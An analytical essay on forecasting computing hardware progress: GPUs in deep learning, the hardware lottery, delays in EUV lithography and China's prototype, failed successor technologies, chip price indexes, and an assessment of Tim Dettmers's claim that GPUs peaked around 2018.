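Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009), in *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, used CUDA to train networks 12 to 72 times as fast as a dual-core CPU running optimized software. One network with 45 million weights took 29 minutes to process a million examples, compared with over a day on the CPU. Networks of this type in earlier papers had fewer than 4 million weights. Programming still required care, because moving data could take far longer than calculating. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices on the GPU took about 20 milliseconds,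 and only 0.5% of that time was calculation.

Raina and colleagues wrote that GPUs had the potential to "revolutionize" deep unsupervised learning, in which a network learns patterns from unlabeled examples. They were right about the hardware, but the breakthrough came from a different method. AlexNet, which won the ImageNet image-recognition contest in 2012, was trained on labeled pictures using just two GPUs. Its error rate was 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) calls AlexNet the tipping point for deep learning on GPUs.

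Even in 2012, some of the best-informed people were still using CPUs. *Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning* (Ranzato, Monga and colleagues, 2012) describes a network with a billion connections, trained at Google for three days on 1,000 machines with 16,000 CPU cores. Andrew Ng was a coauthor, though he had helped write the GPU paper three years earlier. *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems* (Coates, Huval and colleagues, 2013), which Ng also coauthored, described the choice as one between "scaling out" to many machines and "scaling up" with GPUs. According to Hooker, this second team did the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs. That seems to describe only one of the three machines they used, but even the full dozen GPUs were strikingly little hardware compared with 16,000 cores.

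Chipmakers then began designing for neural networks directly. Google revealed its Tensor Processing Unit, a chip built around matrix multiplication, in 2016. Nvidia's V100 of 2017 had units that each performed the 64 multiplications needed to multiply two four-by-four matrices in a single step. In 2005 Steinkraus and colleagues had warned that dedicated machine-learning hardware usually "ends up in disaster" because it was expensive, poorly documented and obsolete within a few years. Those problems all came from having few customers, so the warning no longer applied once GPUs had created a market for neural networks.

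Some people foresaw part of the advance, but none foresaw all of it. A complete forecast in 2005 would have had to say that GPUs would keep outpacing CPUs, that larger networks would keep getting better, and that companies would pay for them. The first prediction was already in print, with a sound reason for it, but the evidence for the other two came mostly after 2009. An investor who read everything could have justified a small bet in 2005 and a larger one in 2009, but would have had no good basis for predicting when the advance would come.

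Searching for forerunners also introduces bias, because researchers publish so many papers that a diligent historian will probably find one that anticipated any given breakthrough. The 2003 patent filing shows that it was possible to conceive of the advance at the time. To know whether it was predictable, one would have to count the equally promising filings from 2003 that produced no advance.

### The hardware lottery

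Hooker uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases in which a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives. The main example is the neural network. Researchers had invented the standard training method, backpropagation, by the 1960s and later reinvented it twice. In 1989 they combined it with the type of network now used to recognize images, but most of the field did not accept the approach until the 2010s. Hooker blames much of the delay on CPUs, which are poor at multiplying large matrices because they spend too much time fetching data from memory.

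Special hardware for neural networks existed in the 1980s and 1990s, but it never had enough buyers to pay for new versions. CPUs were improving so quickly that a specialized chip could lose its advantage within a generation or two. GPUs avoided this problem because video game players paid for their development. Hooker calls this a "hardware fluke" and describes training neural networks as an "entirely unimagined" use of GPUs. It was a fluke in that the designers of early graphics chips didn't intend it, but "unimagined" is too strong for the 2000s, given the 2003 patent filing and several papers from 2004 to 2006 that Hooker cites.

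The 2005 paper records a small example of the lottery. Before choosing neural networks, Steinkraus and colleagues considered several other learning methods, including decision trees and support vector machines, but rejected them because those methods needed to read memory too often for a GPU. Their choice therefore depended partly on the hardware, years before anyone knew which method would prove best.

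It is harder to say whether the winning ideas would have won on different hardware. Hooker admits that this is difficult to model and that there are few data points. One is the capsule network, designed to better handle objects seen from unusual angles. It runs reasonably well on CPUs but very slowly on GPUs and Google's chips, which work best on plain matrix multiplication. This shows that unusual ideas take longer to test on specialized hardware, but not that capsule networks would have been any good.

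*First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) replies that researchers can shape hardware as well as adapt to it. It recommends writing software for chips that don't exist yet, partly to create a market for them. The matrix units of 2016 and 2017 support this, since chipmakers built them for an approach that researchers had already shown to work. But they also support Hooker's argument, because they made that approach even more efficient to run. *Beyond Moore's Law* warns that chips designed for Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, could hold back alternatives such as text diffusion.

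Because of the hardware lottery, scoring a forecast advance as "did not arrive" only means that it had not arrived when somebody checked. A historian writing in 1995 would have listed neural networks among the ideas that had fallen short of expectations. Hooker gives the older example of Charles Babbage, who designed a programmable computer in 1837 but couldn't get parts made precisely enough to build it. Others had to rediscover his main ideas about a century later. Some of the ideas that count as failures today are probably early rather than wrong.

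### Extreme ultraviolet lithography

Engineers correctly predicted that extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography would arrive, but were wrong about the date by more than a decade. They wanted it because its shorter wavelength allows a smaller spot. With the 193-nanometer light that chipmakers had been using, the smallest possible spot, λ/(2NA), was a little over 70 nanometers. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometers, and the first EUV production machines have an NA of 0.33, so their smallest spot is about 20 nanometers.

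Making and handling such light is very difficult. In the machines that the Dutch company ASML sells,

1. a laser hits droplets of molten tin 50,000 times a second and turns them into a plasma at about 200,000 °C, which gives off EUV light;
2. mirrors collect the light and direct it at the mask, which carries the pattern and is itself a mirror;
3. more mirrors shrink the image and project it onto a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive coating.

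Mirrors are necessary because glass absorbs EUV light. Air does too, so everything has to happen in a vacuum. Each mirror has up to 100 extremely thin layers of silicon and molybdenum, according to The Tribune's *Experts see political signaling behind China's EUV claims*. Even so, a mirror reflects only about 70% of the light. After 11 reflections, including the one at the mask, about 2% of the light remains (0.7¹¹).

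The source therefore has to be very powerful, and for years it was far too weak. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* gives its power as about 10 watts in 2007 and 11 watts in 2012. To see why this mattered, suppose a wafer needs 10 seconds of exposure at 500 watts, plus 10 seconds for handling. The exposure time is inversely proportional to power, so at P watts the machine processes

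3,600 / (10 + 5,000/P) wafers an hour.

| Source power | When | Wafers an hour (illustration) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 watts | 2007 | 7 |
| 11 watts | 2012 | 8 |
| 40 watts | 2013 | 27 |
| 125–150 watts | Later | 72–83 |
| 500 watts | Roughly what commercial machines now need | 180 |

The exposure and handling times are invented to illustrate the economics. Reuters puts the price of an EUV machine at around $250 million, and no chipmaker could earn that back at 7 wafers an hour.

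In April 2001, an American consortium of chipmakers and government laboratories unveiled a prototype for extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography and expected chips made with the technology to run at up to 10 gigahertz by 2005 or 2006. In August 2004, Intel planned to use EUV in production in 2009, for its "32 nm" generation. ASML, which built its own first prototype in 2001, told Reuters that the first commercially available chips made with EUV came in 2019. Both forecasts were for about five years ahead, but the chips arrived 18 years after the first forecast and 15 years after the second.

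Extrapolating the power of the source would have led to the opposite error. Its power grew about 2% a year from 2007 to 2012, and at that rate it would have reached 125 watts around 2140. Instead it almost quadrupled in the following year. The published figures may not all measure power in the same way, but that can't explain so large a jump. The jump fits Sood and colleagues' account of technologies that stall and then improve suddenly. Part of the improvement came from firing a weak laser pulse first to flatten each droplet, so that the main pulse turned more of the tin into light. In 2013 ASML also bought its longtime partner Cymer, the American company that made the source.

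EUV eventually worked, but in 2012 there was good reason to think it had failed. It was several years late, and its main component had hardly improved in five years. It succeeded because the obstacle was an engineering problem with no known physical limit behind it, and because the industry kept funding it. The industry could wait because chipmakers were getting much more out of their 193-nanometer light than anyone had expected. This also helps explain the delay, because it made EUV less urgent.

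### The Chinese prototype

The same question is now open for China, which has never been able to buy an EUV machine. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (December 2025) reports that a team in Shenzhen completed a prototype in early 2025. Its main sources were two anonymous people with knowledge of the project. They said the team included former ASML engineers, and the machine could produce EUV light but had not made a working chip. The government wanted working chips by 2028, while people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

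Reuters contrasts this with two earlier estimates. In April 2025, ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, had said China would need "many, many years" to develop such technology, and analysts had expected China to take a decade to match the West. The prototype suggests that China is further ahead than outsiders thought, but it doesn't clearly refute either estimate. According to Reuters' sources, the machine was finished, or nearly so, when Fouquet spoke. He was therefore wrong if he meant a machine that produces EUV light, but his forecast is still open if he meant one that a factory can use, and "many, many years" is too vague to score. The analysts were talking about matching the West, which is much harder than making a first chip with a prototype. China could make that chip in 2030 and still not match the West until 2035, as the analysts expected.

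In 2026 there were still no outside reports of the machine producing a chip. In August, *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) described it as a prototype "with no chips". In October the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex showed a separate EUV light source and said about 90% of its parts came from China. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) puts the light source three to five years from mass production, with power and long-term stability as the main obstacles. *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) reports that experts doubt China can build a viable EUV machine within ten years.

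By its own figures, the start-up's light source is well short of what a chip factory needs. The Tribune reports an output of just over 15 watts from a 1,000-watt laser. At that efficiency, 500 watts of EUV light would take a laser of about 33 kilowatts. The Tribune also reports continuous operation for more than 100 hours, or about four days, but a chip factory runs day and night for years. The light source is also only one part of the machine. The people who spoke to Reuters blamed the prototype's shortcomings largely on its optics, because the project can't get mirrors as good as those the German firm Zeiss makes for ASML.

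ASML's history doesn't reliably show when China could produce commercial EUV chips either. If the Shenzhen team took as long as ASML did to get from prototype to commercial chips, it would succeed in 2043. But Langdao Silex's light source is about as powerful as the industry's was between 2012 and 2013, six or seven years before the first commercial chips, which would suggest 2032 or 2033. Jeff Koch, an analyst and former ASML engineer, told Reuters that China has the advantage of knowing that commercial EUV works. China has also used parts from old ASML machines. These speed up work on a prototype but can't supply a production line.

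China's record with older machines is a better guide to the gap between a prototype and production. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, told Jo that China had claimed a 193-nanometer machine a few years earlier, but that he had not yet heard of anyone using it in mass production. His information may have been slightly out of date. Killian (2026), in *China's New DUV Lithography Machines Mark A Major Shift*, relays a report that Chinese machines of this older type, called deep ultraviolet (DUV), had entered early production, with about five expected in 2026 and 20 in 2027. James compares the five with ASML's 130 a year.

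Most of the people quoted have a stake in the answer. ASML gains if investors think its monopoly is safe, while Langdao Silex needs funding. Ahn suggested to Jo that China may publicize prototypes partly to persuade the United States that export controls are pointless. The next useful evidence would be a working chip, followed by figures for how many wafers a machine processes a month and what share of the chips work.

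### Successors that failed or stayed marginal

Four technologies that large companies backed in public show the other side of the record.

| Technology | Forecast or bet | Outcome and usual explanation | What the incumbent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Josephson-junction computer (superconducting switches, cooled to about 4 degrees above absolute zero) | In 1980 IBM researchers published plans for a mainframe much faster than silicon allowed | IBM ended the project in 1983. A fast, reliable memory chip had proved too hard to make | Silicon chips kept getting faster, so the expected advantage shrank |
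| Bubble memory (bits stored as tiny magnetic regions in a thin film) | Texas Instruments launched a product in 1977 and Intel in 1979, hoping to replace some disks | Several makers quit in 1981. It was slow and needed costly supporting circuits | Disks and memory chips became cheaper |
| 450-millimeter wafers | In 2008 Intel, Samsung and TSMC aimed for pilot production in 2012 | ASML paused its work in 2013 and the effort faded. Nobody wanted to pay for a new set of tools | Factories stayed with 300-millimeter wafers and improved them |
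| 3D XPoint memory | In 2015 Intel and Micron claimed up to 1,000 times the speed of flash memory | Micron quit in 2021 and Intel in 2022. It cost too much and had too few buyers | Flash makers went from about 32 layers of memory cells to over 200 |

All four technologies were physically possible, and three worked well enough for someone to build or sell them. Josephson junctions switched very fast, and people bought both bubble memory and 3D XPoint. A 450-millimeter wafer has 2.25 times the area of a 300-millimeter one, so the promised saving was real too. The comparisons with rival technologies failed because those rivals kept improving.

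That comparison can be put in numbers. If the incumbent doubles its performance every D years and a new technology needs T years to reach the market, the newcomer must begin with an advantage of more than

2^(T/D)

or it will be behind on arrival. Hooker cites an estimate that hardware made from new materials takes 10 to 20 years to develop. Against an incumbent that doubles every two years, the newcomer would need to be 32 to 1,000 times better at the start. Few technologies are, which is one reason why so many promising ones fail. If the incumbent slows to a doubling every four years, the requirement drops to between 6 and 32 times. Past failures may therefore make new kinds of hardware look less promising than they are in a period when silicon is improving slowly.

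The formula assumes that the newcomer doesn't improve and that it competes with the older technology for the same customers. Neither assumption held for GPUs, because gamers funded their improvement while neural networks were still a curiosity. EUV only had to print the finest layers of a chip more cheaply than several exposures with 193-nanometer light.

The table gives the usual explanations, which people settled on after the failures and which may oversimplify what happened. If 3D XPoint had succeeded, its high price might now be described as an early difficulty that Intel wisely ignored. EUV had all the faults that supposedly doomed 450-millimeter wafers, including huge costs, missed dates and toolmakers who needed others to share the expense. Intel, Samsung and TSMC all bought shares in ASML in 2012 to help pay for its research on both technologies, but only EUV reached production.

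### From mechanisms to rates

These cases are good evidence that certain mechanisms exist, because one well-documented case is enough to show that each can happen. Customers in one market can pay for hardware that later transforms another. A single weak component can hold back a whole machine for a decade and then improve in a year. An established technology can improve fast enough to stay ahead of a better idea. A forecaster who knows these mechanisms can ask whether any of them is happening again.

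Inferring what will happen next from how the last leap came about is riskier. Brian, who wrote a series on diminishing returns in machine learning for the Effective Altruism Forum when GPT-4 was OpenAI's newest model, credits most past gains in machine-learning hardware to parallel chips and software written specifically for them. Because engineers can remove a given inefficiency only once, he concludes that the methods behind recent progress have stagnated or probably will within ten years. His argument is sound for each method, but someone in 2005 could have correctly said the same about CPUs and still failed to foresee GPUs. His ten-year forecast also has several years left to run, and Epoch's figure of 1.49-fold yearly growth in chip performance per dollar since 2023 doesn't yet fit a stall.

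Estimating a hit rate requires a different kind of record, one that starts from a complete list of forecasts made at the same time and traces the outcome of each. Hooker supplies a short list. In 2020 she named biological hardware, analog chips that compute inside memory, neuromorphic (brain-like) chips, optical computing, quantum computing and transistors made from new materials as risky directions that needed funding. Because she made the list before the results were known, someone could score it fairly in 2040 if the criteria for success were set now. Even then, six entries are too few for a precise estimate. If exactly one succeeded, and the six were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate of such ideas would run from under 1% to 64%.

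## Measurements of whether hardware is stalling now

A prediction of stagnation is easier to test when people can measure the current rate of progress. Epoch estimates that chip performance per dollar grows 49% a year, which seems to rule out a stall, but such estimates depend on what counts as performance and which prices are used. Around 2010, processors seemed to be getting either 6% or 42% cheaper each year, depending on those choices.

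### Processor prices around 2010

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' producer price index for microprocessors, which tracks the prices that manufacturers charge, fell steeply until the early 2000s and then more slowly. From 2009 to 2013 it fell only 6% a year. In *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?*, Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2017) attributed the slowdown to the method used to calculate the index.

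The Bureau uses a matched-model index, which compares each chip's price with the price of the same chip in the previous period. A faster chip enters the index as a new product, so the index never directly records the gain in performance per dollar. It can still capture that gain indirectly if chipmakers cut the prices of old chips whenever better ones appear. Suppose Intel launches a $300 chip that is 40% faster than last year's $300 chip. Intel would have to cut the old chip's price to about $214 to keep it competitive, and the index would fall 29%. If Intel leaves the old price at $300, the index records no change, even though a dollar now buys 40% more performance.

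After the early 2000s, Intel cut its posted prices less often. Every desktop chip it introduced in 2000 and 2001 had a price cut within a year, but only about 60% of those from 2004 to 2009 did, and about 20% of later ones. Byrne and colleagues could not tell whether customers paid the posted prices, because Intel doesn't disclose what it charges for each chip.

They therefore built a hedonic index, which estimates how much buyers pay for quality and then removes that part of the price. For each pair of neighboring years, their preferred version fits an equation of roughly this form:

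ln(price) = a + b × ln(performance) + d × (0 in the first year, 1 in the second).

The coefficient b measures how price rises with performance, and d is the change in the log price of a chip of *fixed* performance, so the percentage change in price is e^d − 1. The study measured performance with the SPEC benchmarks, which time a chip on real programs such as file compression and weather modeling. It used only prices from early in each chip's life, because the posted prices of older chips were the least trustworthy. On this index, prices fell 42% a year from 2009 to 2013. An earlier version of the study, by Byrne, Oliner and Sichel, found a similar gap for 2008 to 2013, when prices fell 43% a year on their index and 8% on the official one.

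Kenneth Flamm, an economist at the University of Texas, thinks the slowdown was real. In *Measuring Moore's Law* (2020), Flamm finds it in the quality-adjusted prices of Intel's processors, memory chips, and chips that outside factories make to customers' designs. According to the paper, the cost of making a transistor fell by an average of 20 to 30% a year while Moore's law lasted. But Flamm also criticized the official indexes, saying in a 2017 presentation that they had historically measured chips poorly and that the problem was getting worse.

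His earlier work on Intel's prices adjusted for technical characteristics, such as clock speed, instead of benchmark scores. When Byrne and colleagues ran regressions of that kind, they found price falls of only 12 to 25% a year after 2004. The gap between the methods grows quickly when it compounds:

| Method | Yearly fall in price | Price after four years, if it starts at $100 |
|---|---|---|
| Official matched-model index | 6% | $78 |
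| Hedonic, technical characteristics | 12–25% | $32–60 |
| Hedonic, SPEC performance | 42% | $11 |

Byrne and colleagues object that this method relies heavily on clock speed and so misses the gains from extra cores. The method implies that chips didn't improve at all from 2010 to 2013, which is hard to believe given the chips' benchmark scores.

Byrne and colleagues report that the average posted price of new chips fell 11% a year from 2000 to 2013, and that performance rose 29% a year from 2004 to 2013 on the benchmark that gives most credit for multiple cores. As a rough check, these rates imply that the price per unit of performance fell about 31% a year (1 − 0.89/1.29), which is between the two hedonic results. The hedonic index can fall faster than this if a chip with twice the performance costs more than twice as much, because the regression then puts a higher value on each gain in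 speed. Byrne and colleagues also cite a student thesis on laptop processors, which used other benchmarks and found falls of 20 to 30% a year, with some slowing after 2010.

The official figure was therefore almost certainly too low, but progress had probably slowed as well. Byrne and colleagues reported that benchmark performance rose 60% a year in the 1990s, 41% a year from 2000 to 2004, and 29% a year after that. Their explanation concerns Intel's posted prices, so it doesn't cover Flamm's results for memory chips. The press service Newswise also quoted them asking why the price index for computers had fallen so slowly if processors were still getting cheaper so quickly. They suspected that the computer index was flawed too.

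In 2020, seven years after Byrne and colleagues' data ended, Flamm still disagreed with them about how much progress had slowed. Even in hindsight, such a question stays unsettled if nobody recorded the prices customers actually paid.

### From AI Impacts to Epoch

Grace (2017), writing for the research group AI Impacts, reported that computing was getting cheaper much more slowly than before. Over the previous couple of decades, its price-performance had grown tenfold about every four years, or 78% a year. Recent data suggested that a tenfold improvement now took about twelve years, or 21% a year.

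Grace called the finding tentative. The two best sources she could find were Wikipedia's figures for theoretical GPU speed and test results collected by the benchmark company PassMark. Both showed a slowdown, but they also put the current price of computing off the older trend, usually far below it. She thought people might be converting badly between measures of performance. Large errors matter little on long-run graphs, which cover 10 or 15 orders of magnitude, but they can hide a few years of progress.

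Epoch AI has since published several estimates, calculated in different ways. An earlier one, which *Slowdown After 2028* cites, put growth at 39% a year after inflation, counting operations on 32-bit numbers. (These take up 32 binary digits each. Shorter formats are less precise but faster to process.) Another series covers only leading data-center GPUs and includes the cost of the server by dividing the price of an eight-GPU machine by eight. The newest series covers 24 kinds of AI chip and weights each by how much buyers spent on it in each quarter. It measures performance as operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number, so doing twice as many operations on numbers half as long doesn't count as an improvement.

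| Estimate | Chips | Performance | Price | Yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace, 2017 | GPUs and chips PassMark tested | Theoretical speed and benchmark scores | Listed prices | About 21% |
| Epoch, earlier | GPUs | 32-bit operations | Adjusted for inflation | 39% |
| *Slowdown After 2028* | H100 and GB200 | 16-bit operations | Whole system | 42% |
| Epoch, 2023–2025 | 24 AI chips, weighted by spending | Operations × bits | Chip only, in 2025 dollars | 49% |

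The rise from 39% to 49% does not show an acceleration, because Epoch's 90% confidence interval for the newest figure (36% to 66%) includes the old one, and the two series measure different things. Removing the inflation adjustment only lowers the 49% to 45%. Including the rest of the system also makes little difference to the comparison between Nvidia's H100 and its successor, the GB200. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post by Nesov, puts the full cost at about $45,000 per H100 and $55,000 per GB200, which does 2.5 times as many 16-bit operations. Over the two years between generations, that is a gain of 42% a year, compared with about 48% for the chips alone.

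The choice of period matters much more. Epoch finds that price-performance grew only 6% a year from the start of 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB200 and GB300. Someone running the same calculation in mid-2024 could reasonably have announced a stall, but a year later would have found a boom. This is the pattern of steps and waits that Sood and colleagues described. Three years of data contain little more than one such step, so the true uncertainty is probably wider than Epoch's interval, which comes from resampling 12 quarters that aren't independent.

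Epoch publishes its quarterly figures, so other people can check how far the result depends on particular chips. It prices chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves at roughly their procurement cost, while Nvidia's prices include a large profit margin. At those prices, Google's TPU v6e delivers almost six times as much performance per dollar as an H100. But these chips don't explain the trend, because refitting it with only Nvidia's A100, H100, H200, H20, GB200 and GB300 still gives growth of 48% a year.

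By the same figures, average performance per dollar rose only 2 or 3% between the third and fourth quarters of 2025. Blackwell chips made up 79% of spending by then, so most of the gain from switching to them had already come. Another flat period may have begun, even if the long-run rate hasn't changed.

### Dettmers's case that GPUs have peaked

Tim Dettmers, an assistant professor at Carnegie Mellon University and a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, thinks the long-run rate *has* changed. Dettmers (2025), in *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, an essay of 10 December, claims that GPUs reached their best performance per cost around 2018 and will no longer improve in any way that matters. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do everything people can, and much of the essay is about why he doesn't expect it. His argument about hardware runs as follows:

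1. A useful computation has to bring information from far away to the place where the chip does its arithmetic. Smaller transistors make the arithmetic cheap, but they help much less with moving data.
2. Chips already do more arithmetic than their memory can supply. A designer could easily put 10 exaflops on one chip, but the chip would spend its time waiting for data.
3. Since about 2018, improvements have come from features that a designer can add only once. He lists 16-bit numbers, Tensor Cores (matrix units), high-bandwidth memory, a unit that speeds up data transfers, 8-bit numbers and 4-bit numbers.
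4. This list is nearly exhausted. His own research identified the best number formats, and manufacturers have adopted them. Anything further involves a trade-off, such as faster arithmetic in exchange for using more memory.
5. Engineers can still improve the way a rack of chips works together, but those gains will also run out, "maybe 2026, maybe 2027".

He concludes that AI developers can no longer count on better chips to offset the growing cost of larger models, and that they have one or two years of scaling left.

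The point about number formats is the strongest part of the argument. Going from 16 bits to 4 is two halvings, and only two more are possible before a number is a single bit. Dettmers also knows this subject well from his own research. In *My Journey Towards Coding Agents* (2026), he says that Blackwell chips implement all of his findings on number formats, and that he left the field in 2024 partly because its returns were diminishing. He may be overestimating how complete that research is, but he had little to gain from calling his own specialty exhausted.

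The dates fit less well, because three of the six features that were supposed to follow the peak came before it, at least in data centers. Nvidia's P100 of 2016 already had high-bandwidth memory and fast 16-bit arithmetic, and its V100 of 2017 had Tensor Cores. The timing works better for Nvidia's consumer cards, which got Tensor Cores in 2018.

The argument about one-off features has the same weakness as Brian's about parallel chips. It is true of each feature, but an industry that finds a new feature every two years still makes steady progress. One reader commented that the essay ignored memristors, analog devices that might be far more efficient than GPUs.

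Dettmers had predicted limits before. In the late summer of 2020, on a LessWrong thread for forecasts of when AGI would arrive, he listed several physical barriers, including the size of atoms, the heat a surface can shed, the speed of light, and the slowing of on-chip memory as it gets larger. He wrote that chips would reach all of them "within a couple of years" and that AI models would not improve much afterward. He thought another hundredfold gain in capability was realistic, and that better ways of spreading a neural network over many chips might add a further factor of 10 to 100. He said he had held this view for five years.

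In his 2020 LessWrong comment, the limits still lay ahead, but by 2025 he was dating the peak to 2018. The two statements can both be true, because one is about physical limits and the other about performance per cost. But anyone scoring his statements would have to decide which measure he meant, because he didn't specify one precisely either time.

### Fu's reply

A week after Dettmers's essay, Together AI's *Yes, AGI Can Happen* (2025) summarized a reply published by Dan Fu, an assistant professor at the University of California, San Diego. Fu is also vice president for kernels (the low-level programs that run on a GPU) at Together AI, which rents out GPUs and sells software that makes AI models run faster. The company therefore gains if customers believe that better software can get much more out of existing chips.

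According to Together AI's summary, Fu argues that recent training runs, such as those for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4, often used about 20% of their chips' peak speed. Running a finished model often uses less than 10%. Using the chips fully would make training five times as fast, and reaching 50% would make it 2.5 times as fast. At the current rate of improvement estimated by Epoch, better chips would take about 4.0 and 2.3 years to deliver the same gains.

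But engineers can gain from better utilization only once, since nobody can use more than 100% of a chip. It could postpone the slowdown Dettmers predicts even if he is right about GPUs. The two men may be describing the same problem. When they debated on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), Dettmers stressed the difficulty of moving data, while Fu stressed how much performance developers were leaving unused. Fu's 20% is evidence for Dettmers's second step if chips sit idle because memory can't keep up, but for Fu's view if the cause is poor software. Since the utilization figure alone can't separate these explanations, a better test would be whether programmers can raise it substantially on the same chips.

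The 20% may also make utilization look worse than it is. DeepSeek trained V3 largely with 8-bit numbers, and its chips have twice the peak speed for 8-bit numbers as for 16-bit ones. If Fu measured against the 8-bit peak, his 20% equals 40% of the 16-bit peak. When Cotra revised her forecasts in 2022, she thought utilization had risen to about half. Developers may therefore be using their chips almost as well as before, but getting less than the full benefit of lower precision.

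Fu's other main argument is that models lag behind hardware. The models available in December 2025 were trained on older chips, so they were weak evidence of what the newest ones could do. Epoch's sales figures make this plausible, since Blackwell chips made up only 20% of spending at the end of 2024 and didn't pass half until the second quarter of 2025. Developers then need months to install the chips and train a model. The argument is a good reply to anyone who infers a hardware stall from disappointing models, but it doesn't address the price or speed of the chips themselves.

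### Recalculating the gains since 2018

By Epoch's figures, a GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as a P100 did in 2016, after inflation, but has roughly 200 times the performance, which makes it about 37 times as cost-effective. Over nine years, that is an improvement of 49% a year, the same rate as Epoch's fit to the data since 2023. This does not refute Dettmers, because the comparison starts two years before the supposed peak and combines different kinds of improvement.

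The table below starts from the V100 instead and shows each measure separately, as an amount per dollar relative to the V100. Memory bandwidth, which Dettmers thinks matters most, is the rate at which a chip's memory can deliver data. The specifications come from Nvidia. Most of the prices are derived from Epoch's figures, but the V100's price of $10,000 in 2018, or $12,900 in 2025 dollars, is an assumption.

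| Chip | Price in 2025 dollars | 32-bit operations | 16-bit operations | Memory bandwidth | Transistors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P100 (2016) | $7,700 | 1.0 | 0.25 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| V100 (2018) | $12,900 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A100 (2020) | $15,000 | 1.1 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| H100 (2023) | $32,400 | 1.7 | 3.1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| GB200 (2025) | $37,300 | 1.8 | 6.9 | 3.1 | 3.4 |
| GB300 (2025) | $42,300 | 1.6 | 6.1 | 2.7 | 3.0 |

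Dettmers is nearly right about 32-bit arithmetic, which improved only 6 to 8% a year per dollar after 2018. But developers rarely train large models entirely in 32-bit arithmetic, so Nvidia has little reason to improve it. 16-bit performance, which was already good on Nvidia's chips in 2018, grew about 30% a year. Memory bandwidth per dollar grew 15 to 17% a year, although it had fallen between the P100 and the V100 and barely changed between the A100 and the H100.

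These results depend on the assumed price of the V100. If big buyers paid $8,000 for it instead of $10,000, every gain since 2018 would be a fifth smaller. The 16-bit gain up to the GB200 would then be 5.5-fold, which is still far from a stall, but the 32-bit gain would be only 1.4-fold.

#### How much comes from lower precision

Epoch's measure adjusts for the length of the numbers, but not for a chip that is *disproportionately* fast in one format. Nvidia rates the GB300 at 2,500 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Numbers a quarter as long should allow 10,000 trillion 4-bit operations, but Nvidia redesigned the chip to do 15,000 trillion. Epoch's figure of roughly 200 times the P100's performance matches this 4-bit rating. The 37-fold gain in cost-effectiveness therefore splits into three factors:

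- about 4.0 from the P100 to the V100 in 16-bit arithmetic, mainly thanks to Tensor Cores;
- about 6.1 from the V100 to the GB300 in 16-bit arithmetic;
- 1.5 from the GB300's extra speed on 4-bit numbers.

On a logarithmic scale, nearly two-fifths of the improvement came before the end of 2018. A fourfold gain in two years is a doubling every year, so progress slowed after the V100, as Dettmers says, but didn't stop.

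The GB300's extra 4-bit speed also raises the estimate of current growth. Rating the chip by its 16-bit speed and refitting Epoch's quarterly data lowers the estimate for growth since 2023 from 49% to about 40% a year. For Nvidia's chips alone, it falls from 48% to 36%.

Counting every operation equally, whatever its precision, makes recent progress look much faster. A GB300 does about 37 times as many 4-bit operations per dollar as a V100 did 16-bit operations. The match with Epoch's 37 is a coincidence. This gain combines a 6.1-fold improvement in 16-bit operations per dollar with the GB300's sixfold advantage in 4-bit over 16-bit arithmetic, so lower precision accounts for about half of it on a logarithmic scale. Whether lower precision is useful depends on the job. Many trained models still work well with 4-bit numbers, but training with them is harder, and Fu lists 4-bit training among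 the innovations that could still bring large gains.

#### What explains the rest

At 16 bits, the GB200 is 6.9 times as cost-effective as the V100. It has 3.4 times as many transistors per dollar, and each transistor contributes twice as many operations. Operations per transistor rose partly because of higher clock speeds and partly because Tensor Cores take up more of the chip. This increase probably can't continue for long, since a chip also needs room for memory and control circuits.

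Transistors per dollar are a fairer test of whether the underlying technology has stalled. They rose by 17 to 19% a year, much more slowly than the 41% a year that Moore forecast in 1975 for transistors per chip. The rise was also uneven, because a dollar spent on an H100 in 2023 bought fewer transistors than one spent on an A100 in 2020. Demand for the H100 was so high that Nvidia could charge about $30,000 for it. Performance per dollar can therefore stall because a supplier has market power, and it could leap if Nvidia cut its prices, even if the technology stayed the same.

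Dettmers's argument about memory holds up better than his claim about 2018. A V100 could keep its Tensor Cores busy only if it used each 16-bit number about 280 times after fetching it from memory, whereas a GB300 has to use each 4-bit number about 940 times. Shorter numbers partly make up for slow memory, because the same bandwidth carries four times as many of them. But arithmetic speed has still grown faster than the rate at which memory supplies numbers, so programs that can't reuse their data that often will run below the chip's peak speed.

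All these figures are peak ratings. To find out how much cheaper a particular job had become, a buyer would have to run it on both chips, as SPEC does with its benchmarks for ordinary processors. Byrne and colleagues likewise argued for measuring what users get from a chip instead of its technical characteristics. In this respect, even Epoch's measure is closer to Flamm's approach than to theirs.

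### Predictions already due

Some of these claims are old enough to score.

| Claim | Made | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dettmers: physical limits will largely stop progress | 2020 | About 2022–2023 | Wrong. From the A100 to the GB200, 16-bit performance per dollar tripled and bandwidth per dollar doubled |
| Dettmers: AI will switch to wafer-scale chips (chips the size of a whole wafer) | 2020 | "In the next years" | Not by the end of 2025, when Nvidia's ordinary GPUs still took most spending |
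| Dettmers: GPUs peaked in performance per cost around 2018 | December 2025 | Already | Wrong for 16-bit arithmetic and bandwidth, nearly right for 32-bit |
| Dettmers: rack-level gains run out | December 2025 | 2026 or 2027 | Open |
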